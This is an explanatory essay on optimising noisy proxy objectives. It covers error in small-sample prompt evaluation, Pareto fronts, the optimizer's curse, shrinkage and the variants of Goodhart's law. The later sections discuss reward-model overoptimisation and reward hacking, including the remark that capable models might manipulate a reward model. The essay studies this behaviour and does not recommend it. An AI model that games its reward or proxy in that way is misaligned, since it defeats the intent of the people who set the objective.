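# Optimising noisy proxy objectives, and what estimation error does to multi-objective search

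## Proxies, estimation error and Pareto fronts

An optimiser is a procedure that generates options, scores them and keeps the best. Often it can't measure its user's true objective directly, so it scores each option with a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and roughly tracks that objective. The difference between the two is the estimation error. If this error is large and the optimiser has no estimate of its size, the top-scoring options may rank highest because of the error.

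Suppose a company wants a language model to sort customer complaints. The prompt, which is the set of instructions sent to the model with every complaint, should produce accurate sorting and be short, since providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of a word). The company runs a search in which a second language model rewrites the current prompts. A program tests each rewrite on 16 complaints for which it has the right answer, records the share correct and the token count, keeps the best prompts, and repeats the process.

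*MOPrompt* (2025) poses the same problem, minimising token count and error rate together. Real searches also use tests about as small as sixteen items. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, split a development set of 300 items into blocks of 30 and test each prompt on about three blocks on average. Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, have only 37 to 50 validation items for some tasks and split them into eight subsets, one per round, so a new prompt's first test has five or six items. The tests are deliberately small because every item requires a call to the model, and using fewer items per prompt can improve the search. On the same token budget, *MO-CAPO* evaluated up to 5.7 times as many candidates as a baseline that tested every prompt on all 300 items, and it found better trade-offs in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task.

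### The size of the error

Write the proxy as M = G + error, where G is the true value. Here G is the share of complaints the prompt would sort correctly over an endless supply of them. A prompt with G = 0.60 that gets 11 of 16 right has M = 0.69 and an error of +0.09. The token count of the prompt has no such error, since a program can simply count it. (Büssing and colleagues also charge for the tokens the model writes in reply, and that part of the cost is an average over items, so it does carry some.)

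The standard error is the typical size of the error over many fresh draws of items. For right-or-wrong items it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it beside every score. With p = 0.6 and n = 16, it is √(0.24/16) = 0.122, or about 12 percentage points. With 16 times as many items (n = 256), it falls to a quarter of that, √(0.24/256) = 0.031, or about 3 points.

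A standard error of twelve points is enough to put two prompts in the wrong order. If their true accuracies are 0.60 and 0.65 and each is tested on its own 16 items, the better one scores strictly higher only about 54 per cent of the time. With 256 items each, the figure is about 87 per cent. Testing both prompts on the same items helps, because a hard item lowers both scores. If their item scores correlate at 0.5, Miller's formula for paired differences reduces the standard error of the difference from about 17 points to about 12, which is still more than twice the true gap of 5 points. Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's correction for shared passages tripled the standard error.

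The formula gives the exact spread of 16-item scores around a known accuracy of 0.6, but whoever runs the search knows only the score and must estimate the accuracy from it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, tends to be too narrow with so few items. Even with 100 items, nominal 95 per cent intervals in the paper's simulations contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. A prompt that gets 16 out of 16 has an estimated standard error of zero, which is absurd. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, puts that prompt's accuracy between 81 and 100 per cent.

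### Noise and misspecification

Measuring the same prompt again on 16 new complaints may lower its score from 0.69 to 0.56, but over a hundred such measurements the average approaches 0.60. This kind of error is noise. If all the test complaints come from an English-language file while a third of the real ones are in Spanish, the average still approaches a number, but probably the wrong one. This error is misspecification. In symbols, M = G + b + e, where M is the measured score, G is the true score, b is the misspecification error, which is fixed for each option, and e is the noise, which varies between measurements. People often group both errors under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once someone optimises it, but averaging n measurements shrinks e by a factor of √n and leaves b unchanged.

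Re-running the same 16 items averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from which items are in the test. Miller splits the variance of a score into these two parts. In his example with right-or-wrong items spread evenly from impossible to trivial, endless re-runs remove at most two thirds of the variance. Setting the model's sampling temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero makes the re-runs agree, but it may only shift variance from the answers to the choice of items. In Miller's true-or-false example, the part due to the choice of items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. So if a search keeps the same 16 items throughout, a prompt that scores well by luck on those items tends to keep scoring well at every re-test. This error is still noise, since new items would average it out, but re-testing inside the search will not reveal it.

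A learned scorer is a harder case. Büssing and colleagues note that where no right answers exist, another language model can act as a judge and supply the score. A reward model, which learns from preference judgements to score another model's outputs, does the same in training. Suppose the scorer overrates long, confident replies. Scoring the same reply again repeats the excess, perhaps exactly, and testing on new questions does not remove it as long as the prompt keeps producing such replies. Part of the error may be due to chance in which examples the scorer was trained on, and a scorer trained on different examples might err elsewhere. But a search with only one scorer cannot resample that part, so within that search the error is misspecification.

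Reducing a proxy's estimation error can make its misspecification worse, and vice versa. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) studies proxies for a "north star", the long-run metric that a technology company wants to raise but cannot measure in an experiment of a week or two. It rates each proxy on sensitivity, meaning how often it shows a statistically significant effect, and on its correlation with the north star's long-term value. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system, the more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with that value. The short-term value of the north star itself had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. Zito and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is an imperfect measure of misspecification, because the long-term value is also noisy and shared noise can inflate the correlation.

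### One number per option

An optimiser that receives only M for each option has no measure of how uncertain each score is. If one prompt gets 13 of 16 items right and another gets 200 of 256, the optimiser receives 0.81 and 0.78 and keeps the first. The Wilson intervals run from 57 to 93 per cent for the first prompt and from 73 to 83 per cent for the second, and anyone who saw them would at least test the first prompt further before discarding the second. The optimiser gives a lucky score as much weight as a well-measured one, and because it keeps the highest scores, lucky errors accumulate among the options it keeps. This leads to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate.

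Designers of these searches know about the problem. Büssing and colleagues point out that prompts with fewer evaluations could "appear superior by chance alone". When their algorithm picks parents for new prompts, a well-tested prompt can beat a less-tested one on accuracy and cost only on blocks where both have been tested. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't estimate the error. Kumar and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's item scores, and add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean when deciding which prompts to test next. This is a poor allowance for uncertainty in the mean because it uses the standard deviation rather than the standard error. For right-or-wrong items at an accuracy of 0.6, the standard deviation is near 0.49 after both 16 and 256 items, so past the first few items it carries very little information about how well the search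 has measured the prompt.

### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

With two objectives, "best" needs a definition. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates, so any solution that beats a member of the front on one objective is worse on another. Here are five prompts, with their true accuracies.

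| Prompt | True accuracy | Tokens | Prompts that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 900 | none |
| B | 72% | 500 | none |
| C | 68% | 600 | B |
| D | 60% | 200 | none |
| E | 55% | 700 | B, C, D |

The front is A, B and D. Maximising a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity instead would require the user to fix the weight before seeing the available options. A weighted sum can also miss parts of the front altogether, a weakness that Kumar and colleagues stress. If B had an accuracy of 66 per cent, neither A nor D would dominate it, yet either A or D would have a higher sum whatever the weights.

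Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, define it as the volume of the region that the front dominates, bounded by a fixed reference point. With two objectives it is an area. In this example, the reference point is 50 per cent accuracy and 1,000 tokens, and the area is measured in percentage points times hundreds of tokens. Between 200 and 500 tokens the best available prompt is D, 10 points above the reference, which gives 3 × 10 = 30. From 500 to 900 tokens it is B, which gives 4 × 22 = 88. From 900 to 1,000 it is A, which gives 1 × 30 = 30. The hypervolume is 148. C and E add nothing to it. Without B, C would join the front, and the hypervolume would drop to 124. The reference point can have an undesirably large effect on a prompt's contribution.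 Removing A would lower the hypervolume by 8, but by 24 if the limit were 1,200 tokens instead of 1,000.

A search has only proxy values, so the front it builds from them is an apparent front. If C gets 12 of 16 items right (75 per cent) and B gets 11 (69 per cent), both well within one standard error of their true accuracy, B no longer appears to dominate C, and C joins the apparent front.

### From scores to the next candidates

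Büssing and colleagues report that most multi-objective prompt optimisers use NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from 2002. It sorts its population into successive fronts. In the example, A, B and D form the first front, C forms the second once those three are removed, and E forms the third. NSGA-II fills the next generation front by front. If a whole front does not fit, it takes the members with the largest crowding distance (the gap between a solution's two neighbours, scaled and summed over the objectives), so that the survivors spread out along the front. The survivors then become parents, and when the solutions are prompts, a language model does the crossover and mutation. The dominance ranking uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of one test item counts as much as a lead of ten.

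Where each measurement takes a lot of time or money, a search can use a surrogate to choose what to measure next. In Bayesian optimisation, as Daulton and colleagues describe it, the surrogate is a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, fitted to the results so far. It predicts a value for every untried option, together with an uncertainty. An acquisition function then scores how useful it would be to measure each option next. Expected hypervolume improvement, for instance, is the hypervolume an option would add, averaged over the surrogate's predictions. The search measures the option with the highest score, updates the surrogate and repeats. Daulton and colleagues model an observation as y = f(x) + ε, with ε normal around zero. This is M = G + error where the error includes noise but no b, so a surrogate of this kind can estimate the size of the noise but has no term for misspecification.

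### Premature saturation

The progress curve of a search eventually flattens. Saturation is premature if the true objective has stopped improving while the search could still reach better solutions.

A proxy score at its ceiling is different, because M itself cannot rise. A prompt with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets all 16 items right about 19 per cent of the time, and one with 0.95 does so about 44 per cent of the time. Once a prompt has a perfect score, the score cannot show any further improvement in accuracy. A ceiling can cause premature saturation, because the search can no longer recognise a more accurate prompt. But G can also stall while M is far below its maximum, or even while M is still rising slowly through lucky draws. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. On AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four topics, unoptimised prompts already scored around 85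 per cent, and Büssing and colleagues attributed the small gains from optimisation to an easy task that the models had saturated.

The flat curve alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Kumar and colleagues extended their search from 8 rounds to 12 on two tasks, and both hypervolume and best score levelled off near round 8, then oscillated. On one of the tasks, GoEmotions, which asks for the emotions in Reddit comments, the default setting of four retained prompts reached a best score of 37, while a run that retained eight reached 42. So the score was not at its ceiling, and the same prompt generators could apparently get higher, as one would expect under premature saturation. But these are single runs, the larger population also had twice as many prompts tested per round, and a five-point gap could be luck. Showing that the plateau was premature would require estimating G with items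 that played no part in the search, and finding a better prompt that still beat the incumbent (the best solution kept so far) on those items.

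## Why the chosen option is overestimated

Suppose a search has ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 0.60, and tests each one on a separate set of 16 complaints. The tests are unbiased, so the ten scores average about 0.60. But the search keeps the prompt with the highest score, and the highest of ten such scores averages 0.78. Using that score as the prompt's accuracy therefore overestimates it by about 18 points on average.

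Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They were writing about decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Their argument has three premises:

- Each option has a true value G, meaning the value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would arrive at.
- Each estimate M is unbiased given the true values, so E[M | G] = G for every option. The error is all noise, with no misspecification.
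- The decision-maker takes the estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one.

The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value on average if noise can affect which option ranks first. This average excess is called the expected disappointment.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option and b* the option that is truly best. The true value G(c) is at most G(b*), so M(c) − G(c) ≥ M(c) − G(b*). The estimate M(c) is at least M(b*), so M(c) − G(b*) ≥ M(b*) − G(b*). Which option is b* does not depend on the noise, so its error M(b*) − G(b*) averages zero, and M(c) − G(c) therefore averages at least zero. The proof does not assume that the errors are normal, independent or equally large.

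### The size of the disappointment

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Their estimates are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, and since the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It is 0.56 with two options, and rises to 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. After that it grows slowly, to about 2.5 with a hundred options and about 3.2 with a thousand.

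Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because noise alone decides which one wins. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but the disappointments they published for this case were wrong, and they later corrected them (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

| Gap Δ, in standard errors | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
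|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

So the curse shrinks much more slowly than the original paper suggested. If three prompts with true accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 are each tested on 16 items, each is about 0.4 standard errors from the next. The search picks the best one only half the time, and the winner's score is still 9 to 10 percentage points too high on average.

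The correction attributes the wrong figures to a simulation error but doesn't describe it. The figures match the top estimate minus the true value of the *best* option, rather than the chosen one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the overestimate of the chosen option equals this difference plus the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. With a gap of 1.0, the difference is 0.22 and the regret is 0.32, so the overestimate is 0.54.

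All these figures assume independent errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected overestimate is multiplied by √(1−ρ). For example, if testing the ten prompts on the same 16 complaints produced a correlation of 0.5, the expected overestimate would fall from about 18 points to about 13.

### Shrinkage in the normal case

In most searches the options really do differ, so a high score is partly luck and partly merit. How much of it is merit? Suppose the true values are normal with mean m and variance s², and the noise is independent of them, with variance e² (e is now the standard error, not a single draw of noise). Since M is G plus noise, the variance of M is s² + e². The covariance of G and M is s², because the noise adds nothing to it. For jointly normal quantities, the expected value of G given M is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance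 of M:

E[G | M] = m + (M − m) · s²/(s² + e²)

An option's expected true value is closer to the mean than its noisy estimate is, and moving the estimate to that expected value is called shrinkage. If half the variance in the scores is noise, an option that scores 10 points above average has an expected true value 5 points above average.

For a group of prompts with a mean accuracy of 0.60 and a true standard deviation of 0.10, s² is 0.010. Scoring each prompt on sixteen items gives an error variance e² of 0.015, so the slope, s²/(s² + e²), is 0.4. The best of ten such prompts scores 0.84 on average but has an expected true accuracy of 0.70.

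If true values and estimation errors are normally distributed with standard deviations s and e, the expected disappointment is k·e²/√(s² + e²), where k is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options (0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten). The winner's true lead over the mean is, on average, k·s²/√(s² + e²). Both grow with k, so considering more options finds better ones but also increases the disappointment. In the prompt example, noise makes up 60 per cent of the winner's apparent lead, however many prompts the search tests.

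### Does the curse change the choice?

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman sees the "curse" as a naive estimate of the result that is too optimistic, which leads to disappointment but not to bad decisions.

This is right when the errors are independent and equally large and the options come from the same population. The formula then applies the same slope and mean to every estimate, so it lowers the high ones without changing their order. Berman and colleagues found something similar in simulated experiments with equally noisy treatments. Of the methods they compared, picking the treatment with the highest uncorrected average minimised regret best. That average was also the best estimate of the winner's value when the treatments differed a lot. When they were similar, cross-fitting (choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another, then swapping the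 parts) had less bias.

The objection fails when some estimates are more reliable than others. Under a standard normal prior, for example, the true values have mean 0 and variance 1 before any measurement. One option has an estimate of 2.0 with error variance 4, and another has an estimate of 1.0 with error variance 0.25. The first shrinks to 2.0 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.4 and the second to 1.0 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The second option is the better choice, although its raw estimate is half as high.

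With the prior used above (mean 0.60, standard deviation 0.10), the scores of the earlier pair of prompts also shrink, from 0.81 on 16 items to about 0.69, and from 0.78 on 256 items to about 0.77.

A reader of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made up an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. Nine others each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 coins either way, and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of the nine look better than the correctly labelled box, and picking the one with the highest label yields five fewer coins than picking the correctly labelled box.

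Removing a known systematic error does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives an example with twenty options. Ten have true values with a standard deviation of 4, and their estimates are 2 too high on average, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The other ten have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and their estimates are only 0.1 too high on average, but with a noise standard deviation of 10. The best option is probably one of the first ten, but the highest estimate usually belongs to one of the noisy ten. Subtracting the systematic error lowers the reliable estimates by 2 and the noisy ones by only 0.1, so a noisy option is chosen even more often, and the true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.40 on average. Shrinkage would fix this, because it multiplies the noisy estimates by 1/101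 and the reliable ones by 16/17.

### The Bayesian correction and its prior

Smith and Winkler propose computing the expected true value of each option given all the estimates, then choosing the option with the highest one. The normal formula above is a special case. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that this removes the expected disappointment for any distributions, even if the original estimates are biased. It works because each expected value is right on average given the estimates actually seen, and the choice depends only on those estimates, so choosing the highest introduces no bias. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average for a given true value, which the decision-maker doesn't know.

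The guarantee holds only if the prior and the error model are correct. If the true values and the noise each have variance 1, an estimate of 2 should shrink to 1.0. Someone who assumes a prior variance of 4 shrinks it only to 1.6, which leaves more than half of the overestimate. The prior can also change which option is chosen. In the example with estimates of 2.0 and 1.0, the noisier option becomes the better choice again if the prior variance is above 3.5, or if the prior variance is 1 but the prior mean is above two thirds.

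Ben-Haim raises this difficulty about probability distributions when he asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" He proposes doing without them. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, relative to its stated error, and still meet the minimum. But this only replaces a judgement about the distributions with a judgement about the minimum. With standard errors of 2 and 0.5 in the same example, the rule picks the reliable option if the minimum is zero and the noisy one if the minimum is above two thirds.

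A search that tests many similar options can estimate much of the prior from its own scores. If the scores have a variance of 0.025 and the test size implies a noise variance of 0.015, the remaining 0.010 is an estimate of s². Gelman favours a hierarchical model, which does this more carefully by fitting the spread of true values and the individual values together. Someone still has to decide which options belong in the same group.

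Records of past decisions are another source for the prior, but they usually contain outcomes only for the options that were chosen. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions in which systematic error caused 44 per cent of the disappointment. An ordinary regression on the chosen options alone attributed all of the disappointment to systematic error. Their method, which also uses the estimates of the rejected options and treats the missing outcomes as unknowns, put the share at 49 per cent.

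Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then applied the model to 5,610 highway projects in California from 2000 to 2014, treating each contractor's bid as an estimate of the final cost. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the projects cost $27.65 billion. They attribute 67 per cent of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection and 24 per cent to systematic error, and leave 9 per cent unexplained. The split is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 45 per cent for the systematic share. It also depends heavily on 131 projects with a single bid, where selection could play no part, and on the assumption that bids in contested auctions had the same kind of error. Still, the interval for selection starts at 49 per cent, so on this model at least about half of the overrun would have occurred even with unbiased bids.

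### When a second sample does not help

A simpler way to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's value is to measure it again on fresh data. The new noise had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero and selection does not inflate the new score. This method, called sample splitting, needs no prior. It improves the estimate but does not lead to a better choice.

Sample splitting also works only if the second sample measures the chosen option directly. Often nobody has tried that option, so analysts fit a predictive model to past data and use its prediction as the score. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and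 35 used the same model they had optimised against. Four trained a separate evaluation model on separate data, which looks like proper sample splitting.

Bastani and colleagues construct a case where even that fails completely. A treatment has a strength t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. The assumptions are generous to the analyst in every respect but one:

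- The outcomes contain no noise.
- The past treatments are random, spread evenly from 0 to 1.
- The amount of data is infinite.
- The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, which is the wrong shape.

Least squares gives the line a slope of (1 + t₀)/2, which is positive, so the analyst chooses t = 1. If t₀ = 0.99, the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. The model looks excellent by the usual check, with a mean squared error of only about 0.003, because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. If the analyst splits the data and fits a second line to the other half, the line and its prediction are the same.

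The error in this construction comes entirely from misspecification, so Smith and Winkler's second premise does not hold. The line's error is very slightly negative on average over all treatments, but at t = 1 it is large, positive and identical in every sample, and the optimiser selects that treatment. One real trial at t = 1 would expose the problem. Similarly, a second learned scorer trained on new examples is a useful check only if it does not share the first one's errors.

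Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome's sudden drop is artificial, and a more flexible model might avoid this error. In their second construction, the model has the right form, but the analyst regularises it by adding a penalty that pulls its coefficients towards zero. Employment depends on a personal trait and not on the location, but almost all past refugees went to location B rather than A, so the data barely distinguish the trait's general effect from an effect specific to B. The penalty splits the effect evenly between the two, so the model predicts a benefit from matching people to locations when there is none. Models trained on separate samples make the same mistake. Here the data are finite, and the share of people sent to A shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share were fixed, enough data would remove the error.

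In a more realistic test, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement in the United States, using 33,000 past cases and 43 locations. They built the simulation so that no reassignment could raise the expected employment rate. A published matching algorithm, evaluated with its own predictions, still appeared to produce gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees range from 22 to 75 per cent. The size of the false gain varied with the type of model, and the type that did worst changed under other simulation settings.

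An unbiased alternative is inverse probability weighting, which counts only the refugees whose actual location matches the proposed one and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be assigned there. In the simulation, its estimates showed no gain on average, but so few refugees matched that individual estimates varied too much to be useful.

Bastani and colleagues say that this does not prove the real placements ineffective. They sent their criticism to the researchers behind the matching algorithms before publishing it, and one of those teams re-evaluated its results in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). The team applied inverse probability weighting and several variants to refugee matching in the United States. The estimated gains stayed about the same size and were statistically significant in most cases.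 The original evaluation method could have produced a large estimated gain where none existed, but in this case the gain seems to be real.

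## When error makes further optimisation useless or harmful

The option with the highest proxy score can still be the right choice even if its score is an overestimate, as when similar options have normally distributed noise of equal variance. With more damaging errors, true value levels off or declines as the proxy score increases past some point.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four mechanisms:

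- Regressional Goodhart occurs because an optimiser that selects for the true value plus noise also selects for the noise. A prompt that ranks first partly by luck is an example.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design tolerance, for example, so its highest readings understate the damage to expect.
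- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and the action itself breaks the relationship. A developer may pick a site for its measured wind speed and then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a story that may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

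Only regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone, which is the e in M = G + b + e. A fixed error b that is unrelated to the true value G has the same effect within a single search. Extremal and causal Goodhart both require misspecification. In extremal Goodhart, b grows in the region the optimiser moves into, and in causal Goodhart, the action itself creates b. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, who can act through any of the other mechanisms.

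The mechanism at work can be hard to identify from results. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers also tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this causal effect should look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments, which probably do not capture adversarial effects because the models are too weak to manipulate the reward model. The paper adds that its scaling laws may break down for models that can do so.

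### Why a high correlation is not enough

An optimiser picks from the few options that score highest on the proxy. People often defend a proxy by its correlation with the true objective, but that correlation describes all the options together, most of them ordinary.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user for 100 rounds. The proxy and the true objective use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, but the proxy underestimates how far past recommendations change the user's preferences. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the two scores correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest available true score was 56,539. The scoring contains no noise, so misspecification alone caused this failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang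 present the example as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommenders.

If the true value and the error are jointly normal, a positive correlation between the proxy and the true value is enough for further optimisation to keep helping, because the expected true value rises linearly with the proxy score, as in the shrinkage formula. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value is then half the proxy score, however high the score. The top tenth of options average 2.48 on the proxy and 1.24 in true value, and the top thousandth average 4.76 and 2.38.

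The correlation between the proxy and the true value weakens among the selected options, from 0.71 overall to 0.30 in the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it goes to zero as the selected share α shrinks, at a rate of roughly 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. The decline is extremely slow because of the logarithm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to errors that correlate with the goal. For a high threshold m, they show that

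E[G | M > m] ≈ m · Cov(G, M)/Var(M)

They assume that the goal G varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive covariance between G and M. In the result they call benign Goodhart, the correlation between G and M among selected options goes to zero, but the true value still goes to its maximum.

### Heavy-tailed error

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution but slowly in a power law, where the density of an error x is proportional to 1/x^β. A power law therefore has a heavy tail.

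Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of them. To score m, an option worth 1 needs an error of m − 1 and an option worth 0 needs one of m. A high score favours the better option only if the smaller error is more likely. The table shows how many times more likely an error of m − 1 is than an error of m.

| Error distribution | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
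|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 12 | 13,000 | 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, β = 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.04 |

With normal error, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a high true value, but with exponential error, a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 3. The expected true value therefore plateaus as the score rises, which is the first theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The plateau is at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, but at only 0.58 if the average error is 1, compared with 0.50 for picking at random.

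With power-law error, an extreme score is little evidence of a high true value, because it comes almost entirely from an extreme error, which good and bad options are about equally likely to have. As the score rises, the expected true value rises at first and then falls back to 0.50, so selecting for extreme scores ends up no better than picking at random. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical example, this happens even though the overall correlation between proxy and goal is above 0.9999. They also prove that with β near 4, the correlation among options just past a certain threshold can approach −1/2 while the overall correlation approaches 1.

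As a rough guide for power-law error, they suggest that selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between the proxy and the true value. With a correlation of 0.9, that means stopping at about the top half, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide applies when true values have an upper limit. If true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the true values have the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable under selection. When the error has a much heavier tail, that correlation turns negative, though in their example the damage began only when selection reached about one option in four million.

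The two papers define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when the correlation among the top options is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when the expected true value goes to its minimum, and weak when that value stays below its maximum. The fall back to 0.50 is weak Goodhart by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition.

None of this applies to the noise in an accuracy score. A prompt's score on 16 items lies between 0 and 1, so its error cannot have a heavy tail, but many learned scorers have unbounded outputs.

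### When the error depends on the true value

Outcomes can be much worse when heavy-tailed errors depend on the goal, unlike the errors considered so far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse options. As the selection threshold rises, the selected options come increasingly from the group with the heaviest tail, and their expected true value goes to minus infinity. This happens even though every estimate is unbiased, as Smith and Winkler assumed in their account of the optimizer's curse.

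Majka and El-Mhamdi claim in their abstract that when both the goal and the error have light tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of Goodhart effect. Their proof covers only jointly normal variables, and the general claim is false. In one counterexample, half the options are worth 1 and have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, while the other half are worth 0 and have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.57. Among options that score above 1, 76 per cent are good ones, but that share falls to 25 per cent above 1.5 and about 0.1 per cent above 2. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, yet strict selection almost always picks a worthless option, because the options with larger errors are far more likely to score well above 1.

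In the second case in Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is exponentially distributed, the error follows a power law with exponent β, and large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. As the threshold m rises, the expected true value of options scoring above it falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(β−1). Doubling the threshold cuts that value to a quarter if β is 3 and to an eighth if β is 4, so an error with a lighter tail does more harm. This is the opposite of what happens with independent errors, and it results from how the example links the error to the goal.

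### How common is a fall in true value?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. It holds that real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The theorems prove only that certain combinations of goal and error lead to collapse, not how common those combinations are.

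*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. Reinforcement learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to earn reward. The study created proxies by mixing a true reward with a second random one, and optimised them in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. A fall was therefore neither rare nor inevitable in this setting, but the percentage may not carry over to real proxies, which are not random mixtures.

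Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation that does not involve heavy tails, using proxies that contained no noise. A policy's reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable frequencies form a many-sided solid. At first, moving in the direction that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. Once the policy reaches the surface of the solid, it can only move along that surface, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this fall. The turning point may be impossible to locate without information about the error, but some information can be enough to set a safe limit.

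### Correlation under a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use correlation to define when optimising a proxy becomes harmful. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under some familiar pattern of behaviour. The paper represents this behaviour by a base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

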